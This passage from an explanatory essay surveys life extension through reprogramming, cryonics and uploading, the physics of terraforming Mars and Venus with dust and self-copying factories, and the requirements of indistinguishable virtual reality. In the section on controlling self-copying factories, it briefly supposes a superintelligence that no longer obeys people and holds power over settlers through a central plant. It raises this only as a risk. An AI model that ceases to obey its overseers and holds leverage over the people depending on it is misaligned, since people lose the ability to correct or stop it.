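
The first human trial began this year. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded, had permission from the US Food and Drug Administration to test the method on people with damaged optic nerves. A virus carries the three genes into the nerve cells of the eye, and the genes switch on only while the patient takes an antibiotic. According to Scientific American's *World-first*, the company announced on 9 June that it had treated the first participant, and it plans to treat up to twelve people with glaucoma. It hopes to add some with a sudden form of optic nerve damage.

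By late July, the company had announced only the first dose (The Ophthalmologist, *ER-100 Enters Optic Neuropathy Trial*, 2026), so nobody yet knows whether the treatment works. The trial mainly tests safety. Success would be important for the patients, but an eye has only about a million of these nerve cells, and rejuvenating a person would involve trillions of cells of hundreds of types. The company's chief scientist told Scientific American that whole-body rejuvenation is a hope for the future that the company is not working towards now.

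Some ageing researchers are wary of reprogramming. Matt Kaeberlein, co-founder of a company that offers preventive medicine, sees a big upside if it proves safe but warns that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high". The main fear is cancer, because a cell reprogrammed too far may start to multiply uncontrollably. The neurobiologist Pete Williams questions whether the treated cells would truly be younger and whether the method could lengthen life. He also worries that a disaster in such a heavily publicised trial would set back the whole field.

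The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues made a broader case against radical life extension in *Nature Aging* in 2024. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest, and concluded that fewer than 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100 this century unless medicine could slow ageing itself. Curing diseases one at a time has diminishing returns, because an old person who escapes cancer soon faces heart disease or dementia. This is strong evidence against reaching 150 through ordinary medical progress, but it doesn't show what would happen if somebody found a way to slow ageing.

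### How long the trials would take

Even a superintelligence would have to test its treatments on people, and some effects take years to appear. But if it designed much more powerful drugs, it would need less time to confirm that they worked. About 2% of 70-year-olds die each year. If a drug halved that rate, then in a three-year trial about 30 of a thousand people taking it would die, compared with 60 of a thousand taking a placebo, which is a clear difference. For a drug that cut deaths by a tenth, a trial of the same length would need about 50,000 people.

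Harm takes longer to rule out, because a cancer may take years to appear. The sponsors of the optic nerve trial may follow their patients for up to five years, according to a trial directory run by the software company Veeva. Bostrom expects that AI systems just short of superintelligence would not reduce deaths much at first, because new treatments need long trials and then time to reach people around the world. The same delays would apply to a superintelligence's treatments unless regulators changed the rules or the AI could predict side effects reliably.

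Patients wouldn't need proof that a treatment keeps people young for a thousand years, which no trial could provide. A 70-year-old who gained twenty healthy years would only have to live until the next improvement. Supporters of life extension call the point at which medicine adds more than a year of life expectancy per year "longevity escape velocity". Gradual progress of this kind makes an end to ageing much easier to imagine, since no single treatment has to be complete. However, progress would have to continue without long gaps, and each new treatment would have to deal with whatever the previous ones left untouched.

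A large extension of healthy life therefore probably does not require molecular nanotechnology. Bostrom's 2026 paper relies on "rejuvenation therapies" in general and does not specify nanomachines. Nanomachines would be most useful for problems that living cells cannot fix, such as severe injuries and tissue that has stopped working altogether.

### Reviving the frozen

Cryonics, the storage of people in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C after legal death, depends on that last kind of repair. Drexler told his 1985 audience that if he were frozen, he would want to stay frozen until good cell repair machines existed, since an earlier revival would probably leave him very sick. According to Biostasis, Freitas proposes in a 2022 book that machines should scan the brain and begin repairing it while it is still frozen, because warming damaged tissue would restart the processes that destroy it.

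A repair machine can't restore a structure if nothing remains to show what it was. It could rejoin a torn synapse, the junction between two neurons, if the pieces still lay nearby, but not if they had dissolved and drifted away. Successful repair therefore depends on how much of a person's memory and character survives the hours around death, the chemicals used to prevent ice, and the cooling.

The best brain preservation has been achieved under conditions that few cryonics patients have had. In 2018, the company 21st Century Medicine won a prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that its synapses still looked intact under an electron microscope. The company first pumped in a fixative that bonds proteins together, which rules out revival by any present method. Drexler had argued in 1985 that such bonds would not prevent revival by a machine able to undo them. But cryonics teams can normally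 start only after a doctor has declared death, sometimes hours later, when the brain has already gone without oxygen.

Intact synapses may not be enough either. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for a paper published in 2025. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections. The typical respondent put the chance that somebody could extract memories from a well-preserved brain at about 40%. That is far more favourable than the dismissal cryonics often meets, but it assumes good preservation, which most people now in storage did not receive.

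The patient also has to remain frozen until the repair technology exists. If a storage organisation has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. Nearly all the people frozen before the mid-1970s later thawed because equipment failed or the money ran out. A superintelligence that developed repair machines within a few decades would reduce this risk more than it could the damage already done.

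### Surviving as software

Uploading would avoid the need to repair the body. It requires a scan detailed enough to capture whatever makes a brain work as it does, enough knowledge of neurons to simulate them correctly, and a computer able to run the simulation. In 2025 MICrONS, a large American project, published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about half a billion synapses. The data took up 1.6 petabytes (1.6 million gigabytes), and a human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample. The map shows mostly structure, while a simulation would also require data on how strongly each connection acts and how it changes. Molecular nanotechnology could help with both the scanning and the computing, but better microscopes and ordinary chips might be enough.

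Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive being uploaded, even if the copy were perfect. Those in the tradition of John Locke hold that a person continues as long as their memories, intentions and character do, so an upload could be the same person. Others, such as Eric Olson, hold that a person is a living animal. On that view, somebody revived from cryonics might be the original, but an upload could only be a new being with the original's memories. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 54% of the philosophers who answered considered uploading a form of death, and 27% considered it survival.

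If a scan leaves the brain unharmed, the original person wakes up beside a computer running the copy and still expects to die, which suggests that the copy gives the original no extra life. Derek Parfit, who wrote the most influential modern work on personal identity, thought that having a successor with the right psychological connections is about as good as ordinary survival, whether or not the two count as one person. Experiments can't decide between these positions, because whichever is right, an accurate copy would remember being the original and would probably say that it had survived.

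If uploading counts as survival, uploads come closest to literal immortality, because they can have backups. Suppose someone keeps three copies in different places, each with a 1% chance of being lost in any year, and replaces lost copies at the end of the year. If the copies fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million, which gives a mean lifespan of a million years. But a war, a fault in their shared software, or an owner who stops paying for the computers could destroy every copy at once. If the chance of this were one in 100,000 a year, the mean lifespan would be less than 100,000 years, however many backups there were.

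## Terraforming other planets

Terraforming means changing another planet's air, temperature and surface until people, or at least plants, can live there without sealed buildings. Molecular nanotechnology is attractive in medicine mainly because it would be precise, but for terraforming, the quantity of material it could handle matters more. A breathable atmosphere for Mars would weigh more than 10¹⁸ kilograms, and the planet's current atmosphere has about 1% of that mass.

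### What Mars lacks

*Terraforming Mars* (Turyshev, 2026) works out what each stage of the project would require. The table gives pressures in millibars (mbar). Air pressure at sea level on Earth is about 1,000 mbar.

| What is missing | Mars now | What people would need outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 6 mbar | At least 63 mbar, or body fluids start to boil |
| Warmth | About −63 °C on average | About 60 °C more, for lasting liquid water |
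| Oxygen | A trace | About 210 mbar, as on Earth |
| Nitrogen or another inert gas | Under 0.2 mbar | 500 mbar in Turyshev's example |
| Shielding from radiation | 160 kilograms of air above each square metre | About 10,000 kilograms on Earth |

Meeting one of these needs does not meet the others. For example, a person in 63 mbar of carbon dioxide could go without a pressure suit but would still need an oxygen mask.

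### Warming with gas and with dust

The oldest plan for warming Mars is to release its frozen carbon dioxide, a greenhouse gas. Jakosky and Edwards (2018), in *Inventory of CO2 available for terraforming Mars*, added up the carbon dioxide that spacecraft had found. Releasing what is in the polar ice would roughly double the present atmospheric pressure. Soil grains may hold up to 40 mbar more, but warmth from the surface would take about 10,000 years to reach the bottom of a 100-metre layer of soil. Jakosky and Edwards conclude that people could raise the pressure to about 20 mbar, which would warm the planet by less than 10 °C.

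Warming Mars close to the melting point of ice would take about 1,000 mbar of carbon dioxide. Carbonate rocks deep in the crust may contain that much, but Jakosky and Edwards count them as inaccessible, assuming present-day technology. A planet-wide mining industry might be able to reach them. But the resulting air would be poisonous, and people would have to remove most of the carbon dioxide before they could breathe it.

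A newer plan would warm Mars with metal dust. In *Feasibility of keeping Mars warm with nanoparticles*, Ansari, Kite and colleagues (2024) modelled rods of aluminium or iron nine micrometres long and about a sixtieth as wide. The rods let most sunlight through to the ground but block much of the outgoing heat radiation, because they are about half as long as its wavelength. Ansari and colleagues calculate that factories releasing 30 litres of rods a second could warm Mars by at least 30 °C and start to melt the ice. This would take about a thousandth as much metal as Earth produces.

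These rods are an ordinary nanomaterial, not much smaller than commercial glitter. The method does not depend on molecular nanotechnology, though a superintelligence might improve the design or the factories.

The prediction assumes that each rod stays in the air for ten years, which Ansari and colleagues call a major uncertainty. If the rods fell out after 100 days, factories would have to release about 1,100 litres a second to keep the same amount in the air.

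The warming would also stop if the factories stopped. In *3D Global Climate Simulations of Synthetic Mars Warming*, Landefeld and Lesch (2026) replaced the natural dust in a climate model with aluminium particles released only once. Over the following Martian year, the surface was on average 3 °C colder than in a run with natural dust. Their simulation doesn't test the steady release that Ansari and colleagues proposed, and some of the cooling may come from removing the natural dust.

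A 2025 paper led by the bioengineer Erika DeBenedictis argued that such plans deserve serious study. *World Models Are the Right Foundation for Simulating Mars Terraforming* (2026) says that this paper identified better simulation as the critical near-term gap. *An Introduction to Mars Terraforming, 2025 Workshop Summary* (Stork and DeBenedictis, 2025) reports that participants in the Green Mars workshop generally thought people could warm Mars and cover it with plants or microbes in perhaps less than a century. The participants were probably more hopeful than most planetary scientists, but even they expected a breathable oxygen atmosphere to take much longer.

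Plants would be slow to build up that oxygen because most of it is used up when they rot. Only plant matter that stays buried leaves a surplus. Turyshev calculates that an Earth-like supply would take about ten million years if every square metre of Mars were as productive as the average square metre of Earth and one part in a thousand of the growth stayed buried.

### Factories that copy themselves

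To terraform a planet faster than plants can, people would need machinery on the scale of the planet, far more than rockets could deliver. A self-copying factory could start from a small payload and grow using local materials. Freitas and Merkle trace the idea of using such machines in space to lectures by the physicist Freeman Dyson in the early 1970s. Dyson thought they belonged in parts of the solar system where people can't live. A NASA study chapter, *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), proposed that a factory on the Moon could make "seed" factories for other worlds.

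*Terraforming Mars and Venus Using Machine Self-Replicating Systems (SRS)* (Freitas, 1985) applied NASA's figures to Mars. One seed factory weighs 100 tons, uses a megawatt and copies itself in a year. Every finished factory helps to build the next, so after about 24 years there are 18 billion factories, enough to cover the planet. They then switch to extracting oxygen from the rock. At 100 tons a year each, they produce 150 mbar of oxygen in another 330 years.

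Freitas's energy figures are too optimistic. His factories would together use 1.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 85% of all the sunlight that reaches Mars, but ordinary solar panels convert only perhaps a quarter of the light that hits them. He also allows ten million joules per kilogram of oxygen, which is a typical figure per kilogram of mineral. A mineral such as silica is only about half oxygen, and freeing a kilogram of oxygen from silica takes about 28 million joules. Even with these mistakes corrected, the oxygen stage would need only about 5–8% of Mars's sunlight, so they don't rule out his timetable.

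These would be large conventional machines. The NASA study estimated that a crash programme could develop one in twenty years, but nobody has built one. Molecular machines might copy themselves in days and start from a much lighter seed. But if they reduced the growth stage from 24 years to a few months and changed nothing else, Freitas's total would fall only from about 350 years to 330. A larger saving would require making oxygen faster, which takes more power.

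### The energy needed for oxygen

Suppose the goal is 0.2 bar of oxygen (200 mbar), close to the amount in Earth's air. The pressure at the surface comes from the weight of the gas above it, so

mass = pressure × surface area ÷ gravity.

For Mars this is 20,000 pascals × 1.44 × 10¹⁴ square metres ÷ 3.71 metres per second squared, or about 8 × 10¹⁷ kilograms.

Splitting water takes about 18 million joules for each kilogram of oxygen, so the whole oxygen supply needs about 1.4 × 10²⁵ joules. Turyshev's theoretical minimum is slightly lower, at 1.2 × 10²⁵, because heat from the surroundings can supply the rest. Mars intercepts about 2.1 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight, or 6.7 × 10²³ joules a year. Collecting 1.4 × 10²⁵ joules would therefore take about 21 years if the machines used all the light and wasted none.

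| Power that goes into splitting water | Time to make 0.2 bar of oxygen |
|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight Mars intercepts | 2,100 years |
| 10% | 210 years |
| All of it | 21 years |
| 50 million billion watts, using mirrors in space | 9 years |

Even the first row requires about ten times as much power as humanity uses today. Self-copying machines could build the solar panels, but once the panels cover the planet, further copies add no energy.

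The last row is a proposal from the space-exploration site Centauri Dreams to use mirrors to collect more than twice the sunlight that Mars intercepts. The mirrors would have a total area of about 85 million square kilometres, more than half the planet's surface. Self-copying factories are probably the most plausible way to build them. Replication could therefore ease the energy limit, but only if the project extended into space.

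Heat would then limit the pace. Suppose the equipment wastes one joule for every joule it stores in the oxygen and hydrogen. If the work took ten years, the waste heat and normal sunlight would raise the surface to about 20 °C, even with no greenhouse effect. If it took one year, the surface would reach about 210 °C. A superintelligence could design more efficient equipment, but it would still have to keep the planet cool enough for the machines and, later, for people.

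### Elements that no factory can make

Molecular nanotechnology would rearrange atoms, but it couldn't turn one element into another, so supplying nitrogen would be a serious obstacle. Freitas leaves nitrogen out of his plan. Astronauts have lived in nearly pure oxygen at low pressure, but fires start and spread more easily in it, so a planet with forests and cities would need an inert gas to dilute the oxygen.

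Almost 7% of the top 100 metres of Martian soil would have to be nitrogen to supply Turyshev's 500 mbar. Ansari and colleagues report about 300 parts per million of nitrates in Martian sand, which means less than 70 parts per million of nitrogen. If the whole layer were that rich, it would contain about a thousandth of the nitrogen needed.

The alternative is to import about two million billion tonnes of nitrogen. Neptune's moon Triton is one possible source, and Centauri Dreams reports that shipments from Saturn's moon Titan would take eight times as much energy as shipments from Triton. A cargo launched from Neptune's distance would take about 31 years to reach Mars on the path that uses the least energy. An enormous fleet could travel at once, but a superintelligence couldn't shorten each trip without using more energy.

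Making oxygen also leaves by-products that could react with it and use it up. Splitting the water would leave about 100 trillion tonnes of hydrogen, which burns, and extracting oxygen from rock would leave metals that rust. Turyshev estimates that iron already in the top 100 metres of rock could absorb slightly more oxygen than the atmosphere needs, although only where air reaches fresh rock. A mining fleet that dug up the whole surface would increase this loss unless it sealed the rock it exposed.

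Venus, by contrast, has too much air and heat. Freitas would blast the atmosphere into space with pieces of a broken-up asteroid, put a sunshade between Venus and the Sun, and then make oxygen in factories. He expects this to take at least 500–600 years, including about 300 for the crust to cool to 100 °C. *The terraforming of Venus* (1987) describes a 16,500-year project that also speeds up the planet's rotation. Self-copying machines could build a sunshade quickly, but they could do much less to speed up the cooling of hot rock.

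### Possible life and the record in the ice

Warming Mars could destroy the evidence of whether anything has ever lived there. *What We Could Lose Trying to Make Mars Habitable* (Koeppel, Roelofs and colleagues, 2026) compares this to burning the Library of Alexandria after opening one book. The layered ice at the poles records up to 30 million years of climate, and buried ice elsewhere may extend the record by 470 million years. No mission has yet drilled a core from any of this ice. Once warming began, ice would melt or turn to vapour within a few years. Complex molecules preserved in the ground would react, and switching off the dust factories later would not restore them.

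Existing rules don't clearly cover terraforming. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds, but Koeppel and colleagues note that the international policy based on it deals with stray microbes, not deliberate changes to a whole planet. They want rules for planetary alteration and enough money to study the ice first. Their argument supports delay but leaves open whether people should ever terraform Mars.

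Cheap, capable robots could shorten that delay by drilling thousands of cores at once. If they found only fossils, careful sampling might answer most of the scientific objection. But a survey could miss microbes living kilometres underground, and finding living microbes would raise a moral question that more data couldn't settle. The astronomer Carl Sagan held that if Mars has life, the planet belongs to the Martians, even if they are only microbes. Others would accept the loss of some microbes to create a second living world, or think people could warm Mars to benefit its native life. Ansari and colleagues accept that native life could justify strongly protecting its habitat.

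### Keeping control of the machines

A planet covered with self-copying factories is safe to live on only if they stop copying themselves on command. Freitas assumes that his 18 billion factories will switch from copying themselves to making oxygen. If one in a billion failed to switch, 18 would keep copying themselves. Doubling every year, they would number about 19 billion after 30 years.

Dyson's preference for lifeless places answers part of this worry, since runaway machines on Mars would at first have no forests or people to consume, but it is less reassuring once settlers arrive. Designers could make each factory depend on a part that only a central plant supplies, or send it instructions by radio so that it never stores a complete plan of itself. Cutting off the parts or the signal would then stop a faulty machine from multiplying, but settlers would still be vulnerable to whoever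 controlled the plant or transmitter, including a superintelligence that no longer obeyed them.

### Living under a roof

Enclosed habitats would give people room to live much sooner than an open atmosphere would. An open atmosphere at half of Earth's pressure needs more than 13 tonnes of gas above each square metre of Mars. Turyshev calculates that a sealed space three metres high needs only about 1/6,400 as much, or roughly two kilograms per square metre. A million people with 1,000 square metres each would need about two million tonnes of air, and builders could extract enough nitrogen for it from local deposits or the thin Martian air.

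The structure would be the hard part. Air at that pressure would push up on each square metre of roof with a force equal to the weight of 13 tonnes on Mars, and leaks could kill people. Strong, cheap materials and machines that find and mend small holes would help a great deal, so molecular nanotechnology may be more useful for building habitats than for making a new atmosphere. Turyshev thinks covered settlements are plausible with conventional technology too, and recommends building habitable areas before trying to change the whole planet.

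A roofed city is still an enclosure, while an open biosphere could survive the failure of any one building. That is a good reason to want a terraformed Mars eventually, but settlers could not breathe the open air until nearly all of its oxygen was in place, whereas they could move in under the first roof as soon as it was finished.

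## Virtual reality that cannot be told from life

The last item on Bostrom's 2003 list is "fully realistic virtual reality", which he doesn't define. It could be defined by a test. While volunteers sleep, experimenters either leave them in a real room or connect them to a virtual copy of it. On waking, the volunteers can walk about, eat, fall over, talk to people and use all their senses before saying which room they were in. If they do no better than guessing, the virtual reality is fully realistic. The volunteers must be thinking normally, because dreams often fool people despite being poor imitations of life.

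### What headsets leave out

Headsets already come fairly close to lifelike sight and hearing. Good ones show roughly 25 to 40 pixels per degree, across a view about 100 degrees wide. A sharp eye can distinguish about 60 pixels per degree, and two eyes together cover about 200 degrees. But the eye sees fine detail only in about the central two degrees of its view, so a headset that tracks the user's gaze can draw most of the scene coarsely.

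The picture also has to keep up with the user's head movements. Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019), in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, quote an industry recommendation that the delay be less than 20 milliseconds, and ideally less than 7. Light travels about 1,400 kilometres through an optical fibre in 7 milliseconds, and the signal has to go both ways, so the computer could be at most about 700 kilometres away even if it calculated instantly.

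Nobody can lean on a virtual table or feel the weight of a virtual cup. Gloves that vibrate or resist movement imitate a little of this, and weak currents applied behind the ears can create a feeling of tilting. Taste is harder to imitate. In *Ray Kurzweil*, an interview from Press and Appearances, Kurzweil admits that it might be frustrating to sit in a virtual café without being able to eat.

### A room full of tiny robots

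In *Utility Fog* (1993), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall proposed filling a room with microscopic robots that could form solid objects. Each "foglet" has a body ten micrometres across and twelve telescoping arms, which grip the arms of its neighbours. The robots take up only about 3% of the space, leaving plenty of air to breathe. To create a chair, a program makes the foglets in one region resist pressure. The others move out of the user's way, so they feel like air.

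The fog would act on the body from outside, so its designers wouldn't need to know how the brain turns nerve signals into experience. Hall concedes that it couldn't imitate taste, smell or transparency. A mass of foglets would scatter light like a cloud, so the user would also have to wear holographic "eyephones".

Hall estimates that a house would need a quadrillion (10¹⁵) of the finer foglets. At a hundred-billionth of a dollar each, they would cost $10,000 in total. He concludes that only self-reproducing nanotechnology could make them cheaply enough, although the foglets would not copy themselves.

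Weight is a more awkward problem. Hall gives the fog a density of 0.2 grams per cubic centimetre, so a room of 50 cubic metres would hold ten tonnes of it. If the room were 2.5 metres high, each square metre of floor would bear half a tonne, more than twice what most houses are built to carry. If the power failed completely, the foglets would let go of one another and eventually settle into something like clay, so Hall would give them reserve power.

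People could probably tell even a perfect fog from real life. Hall's foglets position themselves to within about a micrometre, but Swedish researchers found in 2013 that people can feel wrinkles as small as about ten nanometres high. The fog also can't fool the inner ear for long. A car that accelerates at half the strength of gravity for two seconds covers about ten metres, so a user who felt the same push in an ordinary room would hit the wall. Hall suggests that the fog could hold people up to simulate weightlessness, but their inner ears would still detect gravity, as they do in a swimming pool.

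### Devices beside the nerves

The Kurzweil Library's *Nanotech-based visualization* quotes Kurzweil's plan for virtual reality that needs no special room. Billions of nanobots would sit beside every nerve fibre that comes from the senses. They would do nothing until the user entered virtual reality, when they would suppress the real signals and replace them with the ones the virtual world would have produced. He described this in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he still expected nanobots to connect to the brain in the 2030s.

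The devices would also have to intercept commands to the muscles. When the user decided to walk, the devices would read the command, stop it from reaching the real legs and move the virtual ones. The brain does something similar in dreams, when it paralyses most of the body's muscles. In The Kurzweil Library's *Interview with Robert Freitas (Part 2)* (2005), Freitas calls the scenario feasible and lists what it would require, including taps on the optic and auditory nerves and robots that can insert signals into nerve traffic.

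Supplying the senses would take about one device per sensory nerve fibre, rather than one at every neuron. Each eye sends about a million fibres to the brain, and each ear about 30,000 for hearing. The skin, muscles and joints contribute perhaps two million, and smell around ten million. Twenty million devices would therefore be more than enough, with some left over for the nerves that control the muscles. Martins and colleagues propose using far more, with a robot in every neuron and one near every synapse, because they also want to connect people's thoughts to computers.

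### Heat and oxygen

The number of devices matters because all the power they use turns into heat inside the body. The table compares four designs. A nanowatt is a billionth of a watt, and a picowatt is a thousandth of a nanowatt.

| Where the devices sit | Number | Total heat at 1 nanowatt each | Power for each if the total is 1 watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory and motor nerve fibres | 20 million | 0.02 watts | 50 nanowatts |
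| Every neuron in the cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 16 watts | 60 picowatts |
| Every neuron in the brain | 86 billion | 86 watts | 12 picowatts |
| Every synapse | 240 trillion | 240,000 watts | 0.004 picowatts |

The brain itself uses about 20 watts, so an extra 86 would be a large heat load, but blood carries heat away well. In a simple model from *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013), the blood flowing through a 1,400-gram brain removes about 53 watts for each degree Celsius of warming. Spread evenly, 86 watts would therefore warm the brain by about 1.6 °C. Common guidelines for implants allow up to 2 °C, which leaves little margin, especially for someone who already has a fever. One watt would warm the brain by only about 0.02 °C.

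Oxygen would run out sooner if the devices burned glucose from the blood, because they would compete with the brain for it. The blood reaching the brain carries enough oxygen to release about 50 watts, and the brain needs 20, so the devices could not draw 86 watts this way. *Chemical Power for Swarms of Microscopic Robots in Blood Vessels* (2023) warns that large numbers of such robots could use up much of the oxygen before it reaches the tissues. Devices drawing one watt in total would use only about 2% of the supply. Ultrasound from outside the head could power the devices without using oxygen, but it would still produce heat.

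Supplying each device with about ten picowatts looks achievable. Hogg and Freitas (2009), in *Chemical Power for Microscopic Robots in Capillaries*, calculate that robots about a micrometre across could each generate up to several tens of picowatts from blood glucose and oxygen. Running a useful computer on so little power is harder. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that a realistic device might take a reading every millisecond and process 1,000 bits for each one. With 2013 chips, this would take about a nanowatt, a hundred times too much. Logic close to what they consider physically realistic would need only about 0.2 picowatts.

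That nanowatt covers only the digital work. Amplifying the faint voltages outside a cell takes at least another 60 nanowatts per channel, according to Marblestone and colleagues. A device inside the cell would avoid most of this power use, because the voltage there is at least a thousand times larger.

Devices placed only on the sensory nerves would use much less power in total, but they would be crowded together. An optic nerve weighs roughly half a gram. A million devices on it, each using 50 nanowatts, would release 50 milliwatts of heat. Marblestone and colleagues calculate that about 40 milliwatts is enough to warm half a gram of brain by 2 °C. If each device used one nanowatt, the warming would be negligible.

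### Getting in, sending data and getting out

Martins and colleagues would inject their robots into the blood, from which they would have to cross the blood-brain barrier, the tightly sealed lining of the brain's blood vessels, perhaps by squeezing between its cells as white blood cells do. About a trillion transport robots would each make ten trips to deliver the robots meant for the synapses. Once inside a neuron, these would crawl at no more than a micrometre a second to avoid damaging it, so travelling one centimetre would take almost three hours.

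In the full fleet, the synapse robots alone would fill between 0.9% and 9% of the brain. Marblestone and colleagues assume, as a first guess, that the safe limit is 1%, while Martins and colleagues cite a recommended limit of 1–10%. Twenty million robots of the size planned for neurons would fill only a fifth of a cubic millimetre.

Communication is also much easier if the system supplies only sensory input. At 1,000 bits a second per nerve fibre, the whole body would need about 20 billion bits a second, which an ordinary optical fibre can carry. Martins and colleagues plan for almost three million times as much, carried by a network of optical fibres filling 30 cubic centimetres of the brain. Getting data out of the body without wires is harder. Marblestone and colleagues find that radio would need too much power at high data rates, and consider infrared light or ultrasound more promising.

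Martins and colleagues describe the procedure as fully reversible, but a robot that has broken down can't leave by itself. If 86 billion robots lasted 20 years on average, as Freitas estimates for his artificial red cells, about 140 would fail every second. A robot that failed while blocking a nerve fibre would be worse than one that simply stopped working, so the safe design lets natural signals through whenever it loses power.

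A system that passes the test can also simulate leaving the virtual world, so users could never be sure from their senses alone that they were back. They would have to trust whoever controlled the devices.

### What implants can do now

Today's implants reach a tiny fraction of the nerves involved. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, uses a device with 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 20,000 fibres that full virtual reality would need. According to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, the company's trials had 21 participants at the end of January 2026. In 2024 Musk had predicted a thousand patients by 2026. The paralysed participants move cursors and play video games by thought, which involves reading signals from the brain. Virtual reality also requires sending signals to it.

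Neuralink's planned implant for blind people, Blindsight, would write signals to the brain. It would use a camera's images to control electrodes in the visual cortex, making the user see spots of light called phosphenes. In 2025 a Neuralink engineer said that a monkey with the implant had looked towards such a spot at least two-thirds of the time. On 3 December 2026 Musk said that the first human operation was imminent (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*). He had earlier promised one by the end of 2025.

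Implants in the eye are further along. In July 2026 Science Corp gained approval to sell one in Europe (Landymore (2026), *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*). It is a chip two millimetres square with 378 pixels, for people who have lost their central vision. Frank Holz and colleagues reported in October 2025 that 26 of the 32 people who completed a year with it could see significantly more sharply. The picture has no colour and covers only a small part of the field of view.

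Researchers have restored some touch as well. In January 2025 Giacomo Valle and colleagues reported that two people with spinal injuries had felt edges and movement across the skin when electrodes stimulated the part of the brain that handles touch. They felt these sensations only in small areas of the hand, while lifelike virtual reality would have to produce sensations across the whole body.

### Knowing which signals to send

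More electrodes would not be enough. An engineer who could make any of the 20 million fibres fire at will would still have to know which ones to fire, and when, to make someone taste coffee.

Devices close to the sense organs could learn much of this by recording. They would record the signals in every fibre while the user drank real coffee, then play them back later. If every fibre carried exactly the same signals as before, the brain could not tell the difference. But people move their eyes several times a second, and each movement changes the signals the retina sends. The system would therefore need to predict the right signals for movements and scenes it had never recorded. Machine learning is well suited to this, given months of recordings from each user.

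The visual cortex is much harder to work with. Finance.ua's *Neuralink готовит имплант Blindsight для восстановления зрения* reports that scientists warn even about 45,000 electrodes would produce a blurred image. Ione Fine and Geoffrey Boynton of the University of Washington reached this conclusion from simulations in 2024. Each electrode activates many cells at once, and each cell normally responds to a different pattern in its own overlapping patch of the view, so an electrode doesn't act like a pixel. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said in October that the biggest problem in brain technology is writing to the brain, not reading it, according to AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*.

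Brains also differ, so a pattern that makes one person see a red square may make another see something else. Even a superintelligence would therefore need many rounds of experiments, and these would require human volunteers because a monkey can show that it saw a spot but can't describe what the spot looked like.

The brain can learn to interpret a very crude signal, which makes up for some of the engineers' ignorance. Cochlear implants have at most about two dozen electrodes for the ear's 30,000 hearing fibres, yet after some months many users can follow speech in a quiet room. But music often still sounds poor to them, so learning does more to make an implant useful than to make its signals indistinguishable from natural sensation.

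### A world for an uploaded mind

An uploaded mind would need no implants, because the computer running it could feed a simulated world directly into its simulated nerves. If that world took ten times too long to compute, the computer could run the mind ten times more slowly, and the person would not notice the delay. Researchers would still have to find the right signals, but they could inspect every simulated neuron and repeat a test from exactly the same starting point. If uploads are conscious, the mind being tested would really experience each test.

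The simulated world could be much simpler than the real one. Nobody can see the atoms in a table, so the computer would have to simulate fine detail only where someone was looking through a microscope. Realistic people would be harder to simulate than objects, but a superintelligence could presumably play all of them.

### Whether it needs molecular nanotechnology

Hall's fog clearly needs molecular nanotechnology, and a robot in every neuron almost certainly does too, but simulating sight and sound does not. In a talk for Big Think, Kurzweil said he expected glasses that send images to the retina to become almost as realistic as life well before nanobots entered the body. Better headsets, gloves and moving platforms could probably provide most of what people want from virtual reality, including meetings, travel and games, without passing the full test.

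Virtual reality that cannot be told from life would probably require direct access to millions of nerve fibres. Marblestone and colleagues report that the number of neurons scientists can record at once had doubled every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from 1,000 channels to 20 million would take about a century. A superintelligence might reach that number much faster, and it might use biology instead of tiny machines. In 2021 doctors reported that they had partly restored a blind man's sight by giving cells in his retina a gene for a light-sensitive protein. With special goggles, he could find and count objects on a table.

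Light can already control some nerve cells precisely without an implant. In April 2025 James Fong and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that they had aimed laser pulses at individual colour-sensing cells in the eyes of five people, who saw a blue-green more intense than any natural colour. The researchers had first mapped the cell types in a small patch of each retina. Molecular nanotechnology might eventually extend such control to every sense, but someone would still have to map the cells involved.
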